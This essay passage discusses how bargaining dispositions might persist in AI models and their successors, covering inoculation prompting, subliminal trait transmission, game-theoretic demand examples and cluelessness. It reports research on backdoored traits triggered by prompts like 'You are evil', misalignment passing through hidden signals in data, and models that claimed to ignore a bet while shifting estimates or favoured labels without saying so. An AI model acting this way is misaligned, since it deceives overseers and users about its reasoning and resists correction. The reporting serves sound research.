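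A model can also keep a disposition that its usual behavior doesn't reveal, as with the backdoors left by inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique on models learning from insecure code. The models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought back the malicious behavior. Even instructions that only mentioned writing code, secure or not, brought back some of it.

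Changing a prompt can also hide traits that developers want. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk found that a model trained under one fixed prompt may show what it learned only when that prompt is present, even if the prompt's wording is arbitrary. A company might train a model to make conditional commitments, later change its standard instructions, and wrongly conclude that the training hadn't lasted. Varying the prompt's wording during training reduced this problem, but in the inoculation experiments it also made the model show more of the unwanted trait.

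For bargaining, a disposition that persists only under some instructions could be worse than none. Developers can't easily vouch for a model that makes careful commitments under its usual instructions and reckless ones under others, and a counterpart may discover the difference before they do.

Developers have some means of protecting a disposition while they teach a model something else. The Center describes a method called inoculation adapters, in which developers train a small add-on to have an unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns a new task, and then remove it. The model has less pressure to learn the trait because the add-on already supplies it. A company that wanted a better negotiator could attach an add-on trained to make flat demands, and the model might learn the negotiating skill without the demands. The method did well in tests on five families of models, although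 the size of its advantage over older methods is uncertain and every version involved some trade-off. The Center has since narrowed this line of research to malevolent personas, for which spite would matter most.

### What successors inherit

An AI that is free to design its successor is in much the same position as one that can rewrite itself. By its own standards, it should pass on its goals, but only the tactics it still thinks are good. But the AIs that help build new models today work for companies that have their own plans for those models. In Tice and colleagues' question about successors, the aligned choice was to give the successor the developers' goals, even at the expense of the model's own. The better aligned an AI is, the less it will deliberately preserve a disposition its developers didn't ask for, so a lasting disposition would have to be part of what the developers specify.

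Dispositions can also pass to a successor without anyone intending it, because companies often train new models on text that older ones wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it produce lists containing only numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

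Misalignment passed on in the same way. After training on numbers from a model that had learned to write insecure code, the copy gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. When the copy trained instead on the misaligned model's working for school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for copies of well-behaved models, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment.

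Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect in ordinary prose. A model told to love a certain animal paraphrased existing text, and training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A developer could not have noticed the effect by reading the training data.

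These experiments give some evidence that a trained disposition would last, but only part of it was passed on. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about half the time, while a copy trained on numbers generated by such a model did so about a tenth of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differed in form. If each handover kept only a fifth of a trait, two handovers would leave 4%.

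Cloud and colleagues also found that the hidden channel worked reliably only when the teacher and student models started from the same weights or closely matched ones. They proved that for two such networks, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data generally moves the student towards what the teacher has learned. A company that trains its next model from fresh weights would therefore probably cut off the channel. This kind of inheritance seems most likely between such rebuilds, when companies often train a model on its own successful attempts at many tasks.

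Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that it is reliable even there. LoRA is a training method that uses less compute because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests on small open models, the effect was strong only when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on context. One model named the wolf about 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards when given the same instructions as in training. The trained model did so 20% of the time when the researchers instead told it that it was ChatGPT, and 13% of the time with no instructions.

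The title may claim too much, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and their proof doesn't depend on LoRA. But Nief and colleagues give good reason not to count on hidden signals to carry a bargaining disposition forward. Developers who want their next model to have a particular disposition can train the model on text that openly describes and explains it, which doesn't require matching weights.

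### When a model helps to judge its successor

Cloud and colleagues note that companies increasingly use language models to produce training data for better ones. Companies can also ask a model to judge how well a new one performs. An AI in this role can influence its successor through the estimates, grades and advice people ask it for, even if it isn't allowed to choose the successor's goals.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own values affect such answers. In one test, the user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should have favoured the good cause half the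 time. GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus did so about 90% of the time. Claude models often insisted that they were ignoring the bet while they revised their estimates until the good cause would get the money.

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar bias in career advice. A user with an interesting job asked for research on whether to leave it for a better-paid but duller one. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI in this test, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

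In the test closest to building a successor, an agent had to choose the best of four answers to each question. All the answers came from one model, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Without bias, both figures would have been 25%. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on one of the two sets of questions. Neither agent told the user that labels had affected its choices. In a smaller experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

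The researchers warn against using these results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. Many of the biases were small, and none of the tests involved high-stakes work or bargaining.

Small biases could still matter in training. If the Anthropic agent's lean applied to a choice between two equally good answers, it would pick the favoured one about 59% of the time. If a grader had a similar lean towards conditional commitments over flat demands, training that compares answers and reinforces the better-graded ones, as Kimi's did, would make conditional commitments steadily more common. This could turn a mild preference in the grader into a firm habit in its successor. A grader that favoured flat demands would have the opposite effect. This is an extrapolation, but a disposition could last this way without shared weights or any intention to preserve it.

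Developers can remove some of these biases. When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load the questions and answers without the labels, both agents became impartial. A preference about bargaining would be harder to deal with because it concerns what the answers say, and a grader has to read them. Developers would have to compare the grader's grades with those of people, or of models that don't share its preferences.

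## Whether lasting influence could be steered towards better outcomes

A developer might give an AI a bargaining disposition that lasts through many successors but makes conflict more likely. Even a simple choice, such as whether to train an AI to ask for more or less, is hard to get right.

### Dividing a pie of 100

Suppose an AI and a counterpart each demand a share of a pie worth 100. If the demands add up to more than 100, they fight and destroy the pie. The AI's developer expects the counterpart to demand 40 with probability 0.2, 50 with probability 0.5 and 60 with probability 0.3.

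If the AI demands 40, the two demands are always compatible, so it gets 40. If it demands 50, it fails against a counterpart that demands 60, so it averages 0.7 × 50 = 35. If it demands 60, it succeeds only against a counterpart that demands 40, so it averages 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| AI's demand | Average share if the counterpart can't foresee the demand | Chance of conflict | Share if the counterpart foresees the demand and asks for the rest |
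|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| **50** | 35 | 30% | 50 |
| **60** | 12 | 80% | 60 |

When the counterpart can't foresee what the AI will demand, the lowest demand is best for both sides. The counterpart averages 51 against an AI that demands 40, and 33 against one that demands 50. But if the counterpart knows the AI's demand and knows the AI won't back down, the counterpart does best to ask for exactly what remains. The lowest demand is then the worst for the AI, because the AI gets whatever it demands.

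Let *f* be the chance that the counterpart foresees the demand. Demanding 50 then earns 50*f* + 35(1 − *f*), or 35 + 15*f*, which is more than demanding 40 earns whenever *f* is above one third. Demanding 60 earns 12 + 48*f* and becomes the best choice when *f* is above about 70%. Demanding 40 never leads to conflict, even when it is no longer the most profitable choice. If *f* is one half, it earns 40, while demanding 50 earns 42.5 but leads to conflict 15% of the time.

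A soft demand can even cause fights if the counterpart overestimates how soft the AI is. Suppose the counterpart hears that the developer trained its AI to avoid conflict, guesses that the AI will accept less than it demands, and adds 10 to each of its own possible demands. An AI that holds firm at 40 now fights 30% of the time and earns 28 on average. If it had demanded 50 from a counterpart that hadn't heard about the training, it would have fought just as often and earned 7 more.

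The developer could instead let the AI demand 50 and back down to 40 after a clash. Against the original counterpart, the AI would get 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47 on average and avoid every fight. But a counterpart that expects the AI to back down will always ask for 60, leaving the AI with 40. Binding the AI to 50 unconditionally would prevent this but bring back the risk of conflict.

### Other ways to push in the wrong direction

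The developer in this example knew how likely each demand was, but a developer in 2026 has to guess how future AIs will bargain, including those that other companies will train partly in response to its own AIs. A disposition that works well against one year's agents may make an AI easier for the next year's agents to exploit.

Training can also change more than the developer intended, as the experiments on insecure code showed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a milder example. If Anthropic taught Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't help the user, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about other people's needs. Similarly, an AI that learns to accept every fair split might come to give way under pressure.

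The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished work on whether models become spiteful when they train in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Haggling over a fixed sum is close to such a game, so training on ordinary negotiation might also make models spiteful.

Teaching AIs to make credible commitments is risky because the same skill makes both deals and threats believable. Suppose this training would prevent a fight in 10% of disputes but lead one side to make a threat in another 20%. If targets refuse 30% of the threats and the threateners carry those out, the training causes new fights in 6% of disputes but still reduces conflict overall. If it leads to threats in 40% of disputes, it causes new fights in 12% and increases conflict overall. No one yet has a good way to estimate these figures for advanced AIs.

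Some funders of such work share this worry. Emery Cooper, Chi Nguyen and Caspar Oesterheld sought money on Manifund, a funding platform, for a project to improve how AIs reason about decision theory. They are mainly interested in acausal interactions, in which agents reason about each other without causal contact. Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, considered the subject extremely difficult and "sign uncertain", meaning even successful work might not help on balance. He still thought some people should work on it, trusted this team to weigh the risks, and later gave them the rest of his grant budget. His trust makes sense if careful researchers can eventually tell which changes would help. They may not be able to if the evidence they need appears only once advanced AIs are already bargaining.

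### When no single probability is justified

A developer could accept all these worries, estimate each probability as well as possible and choose the option with the best average result. In the pie example, if it puts *f* at 30%, it should train its AI to demand 40, because demanding 50 would earn only 39.5 on average. If it puts *f* at 40%, it should train the AI to demand 50, which would earn an average of 41. But the developer may have no evidence that favours one estimate over the other.

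Some philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with a set of probabilities rather than one, an approach with a long history according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) count one option as better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set and better under at least one. If the developer can't rule out any value of *f* between 10% and 60%, demanding 50 earns between 36.5 and 44, while demanding 40 earns 40. Neither demand counts as better, so the developer may choose either.

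The same difficulty applies to the product *r* × *s* × Δ. Suppose *r* and *s* are each one fifth, and Δ could be anything from −50 to 100. The expected benefit then lies between −2 and 4. A lower chance of influence moves both figures closer to zero, but the developer still doesn't know whether the work would do good or harm.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two charities. A donor can save a child from malaria, which is worth 10, or grant a wish to a critically ill child, which is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the donation is worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. Saving lives might affect population growth and much else, so the chance of running out after the malaria donation could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. That donation is therefore worth between −60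 and 15. The donor can't rank the two charities, although it seems intuitively clear that the donor should save the child from malaria.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

Kollin and colleagues suggest that the donor "bracket" the effects that make the comparison impossible and decide based on the rest. In the charity example, the donor sets aside the effects on future generations and pays to save the child.

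The simplest way to do this is to set aside each person for whom the comparison is unclear, but it can lead to a bad choice. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. Nobody has any idea which one that is, so it is unclear which option is better for Ben and which is better for Cara. A donor who sets both aside will choose A for Ann's sake, even though B is certain to produce 20 in total and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here all three people form such a group, and B is better for them as a whole.

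Bracketing gives altruists a reason to work on something other than AI bargaining. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours near-term work, since people are generally more clueless about the far future. Some philosophers reply that certain events, such as human extinction, would lock in the future and so make distant effects predictable. Kollin and colleagues answer that the effect of present actions on those events remains unclear. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. Their answer applies to bargaining research too, because it aims to influence decisions that later agents can't undo. All four researchers have themselves worked on how AIs should bargain or make commitments.

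Clifton expresses some doubts about the theory in a shorter account of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. The theory can rank three options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. It also needs a way to divide up the effects of an action, and Clifton thinks that dividing them by person or by region of space and time doesn't work well. There is also no satisfactory account yet of how to apply bracketing to a series of decisions, including when to gather more information.

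In the discussion of Clifton's account, one reader objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets, so altruists can't set aside AI risk as a matter for the far future. Another participant replied that someone must still show that a particular intervention would lower the risk in expectation, and doubted that anyone could. The objection makes bargaining research relevant even under bracketing, because a war between AIs could kill people alive today. But researchers would still have to find a change that makes such a war less likely.

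Another reader worried that altruists who bracket may never learn about the things they set aside. That worry is a good reason to study how AIs bargain before trying to change it, because research may show which changes would help.

### Can more cautious changes avoid the problem?

The Center on Long-Term Risk looks for interventions that seem beneficial even after accounting for deep uncertainty about the long-term future. For AI bargaining, its researchers favour leaving AIs' demands as they are, correcting only clear errors in reasoning, and keeping options open.

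The case for leaving demands alone rests on safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off whatever the original strategies were. A developer therefore doesn't need to know which strategies are likely, and imprecise probabilities matter much less. In the pie example, suppose the AI would demand 50 anyway, and the two sides agree on a fallback that gives each side 30 after a clash. The AI's average rises from 35 to 44, and the two sides' combined average from 68 to 86.

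As in the earlier race to commit, the fallback can do harm if the AI counts on it when choosing its demand. An AI that thinks its counterpart can't foresee its demand would then ask for 50 instead of 40. The chance of a clash would rise from 0% to 30%, and the combined average would fall from 91 to 86, or to 68 if the counterpart didn't use the fallback.

SPIs also protect only the parties to a dispute. Two hostile AIs that stop destroying each other's weapons may have more left to use against people.

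A developer can correct unambiguous errors without deciding what an AI should demand. For example, if a model wrongly identifies an arrangement as an SPI, people can correct it without predicting the future. But accurate reasoning sometimes leads to more conflict. Suppose an AI demands 40 because it wrongly believes that no counterpart can foresee its demand. If it learns that half of them can, it will demand 50, and the chance of conflict will rise from 0% to 15%.

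Correcting narrow mistakes is safer than retraining a model's whole approach to bargaining, but it may prevent few conflicts. DiGiovanni thinks such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and isn't sure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones.

Keeping options open puts off the choice until someone understands the situation better. This works only if understanding improves in time and whoever makes the choice has good aims, since an AI that wants to do harm can use an open option just as well. An AI that is willing to change course can also be exploited, for example by being pushed to lower its demand from 50 to 40. An option to use SPIs carries less of this risk, because the AI keeps its demand and changes only what happens if demands clash.

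Keeping SPIs available, while AIs choose their demands as if no fallback existed, comes closest to avoiding the worry that influence could push outcomes in the wrong direction. Promoting SPIs could still go wrong, and the Center has studied when doing so might undermine them. It planned to work out in 2026 when its proposals would be safe to carry out and which developments would show that it was time to do so. Much of this research isn't public, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it answers the worry.

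### Would developers act?

Even a good proposal will have no effect unless AI companies adopt it or their models learn it from public text. Cooper, Nguyen and Oesterheld argue that they can't leave the work to future researchers with AI assistants. They think an AI inclined towards causal decision theory could spread that view through conversation, since most people know little about decision theory and can consult a model more easily than an expert. Early AIs might then shape people's views for a long time, even if neither the AIs nor the people mention decision theory.

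Companies might also push their models towards CDT, either without noticing or to make them easier to control. Cooper, Nguyen and Oesterheld expect AIs' skill at reasoning about acausal interactions to lag behind other skills such as persuasion, so they fear that these interactions may begin while AIs are still bad at reasoning about them.

The Kimi experiment supports the worry about accidental training. But two leading models still favour functional decision theory, so any training they have had with other agents hasn't made causal decision theory their stated view.

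The three plan to prepare system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), guidance for the contractors who rate models' answers, and datasets, all as close to ready for use as possible when they approach a company. They could also publish good examples of reasoning about decision theory for models to learn from, which needs no company's agreement. They hope to become the people that companies consult when a relevant question arises, but companies would first have to recognise such a question.

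Some of their aims have everyday uses that might interest a company. For example, a model that advises many drivers to take the same shortcut could create a traffic jam. It would give better advice if it accounted for the effect of all its copies recommending the same thing.

Cooper, Nguyen and Oesterheld report that Anthropic has shown much interest in their conceptual reasoning dataset, which tests models on questions without an answer key, such as philosophical ones. Companies have many motives for wanting models to handle such questions better, so this interest is only weak evidence that Anthropic would change how its models bargain.

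The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to persuade companies too. In 2025 it began drafting policies that would make advanced AIs more likely to use SPIs, and it planned to turn these policies into practical requests in 2026 with advice from contacts at the companies. DiGiovanni plans to address technical staff who decide on training, deployment and commitments but may not know the theory. He would show them mistakes by leading models, explain how current practices could accidentally rule out SPIs, and suggest cheap remedies. He doesn't intend to push for expensive or far-reaching changes at this stage.

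DiGiovanni also thinks it is less controversial to ask companies not to close off SPIs than to ask them to make SPIs a priority. A company in a close race is more likely to agree to the smaller request. But he acknowledges that even if it does, its AIs might not start using SPIs until after conflicts have broken out.

### Rules that companies already publish

A company could try to influence how its models bargain by adding bargaining rules to the documents it already publishes about their behaviour. Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, so changes to the text can change the model. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, but it favours clear rules when "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". The same reasoning applies in the pie example, where a counterpart asks for more if it expects the AI to back down.

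Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes Claude less predictable. In a negotiation, this could make Claude's demands harder to foresee, which lowers *f* and so favours softer demands. But it would also make Claude's promises harder to verify.

A bargaining rule in the constitution might not apply to every system that matters, because the document covers Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. Anthropic also expects to make important changes to the document, so it could add such a rule fairly easily and remove it just as easily later.

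OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that the document includes public commitments about its own conduct, such as never using system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally make the model less objective. Such promises show that a company can bind itself in public, but before relying on a similar promise about how OpenAI's models bargain, a rival AI would need stronger evidence that the models actually follow the rule.

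OpenAI also doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be deciding moral questions very broadly. A company with that attitude may be reluctant to choose a standard of fairness for its AIs, and more willing to consider a proposal that leaves the AIs' demands unchanged.
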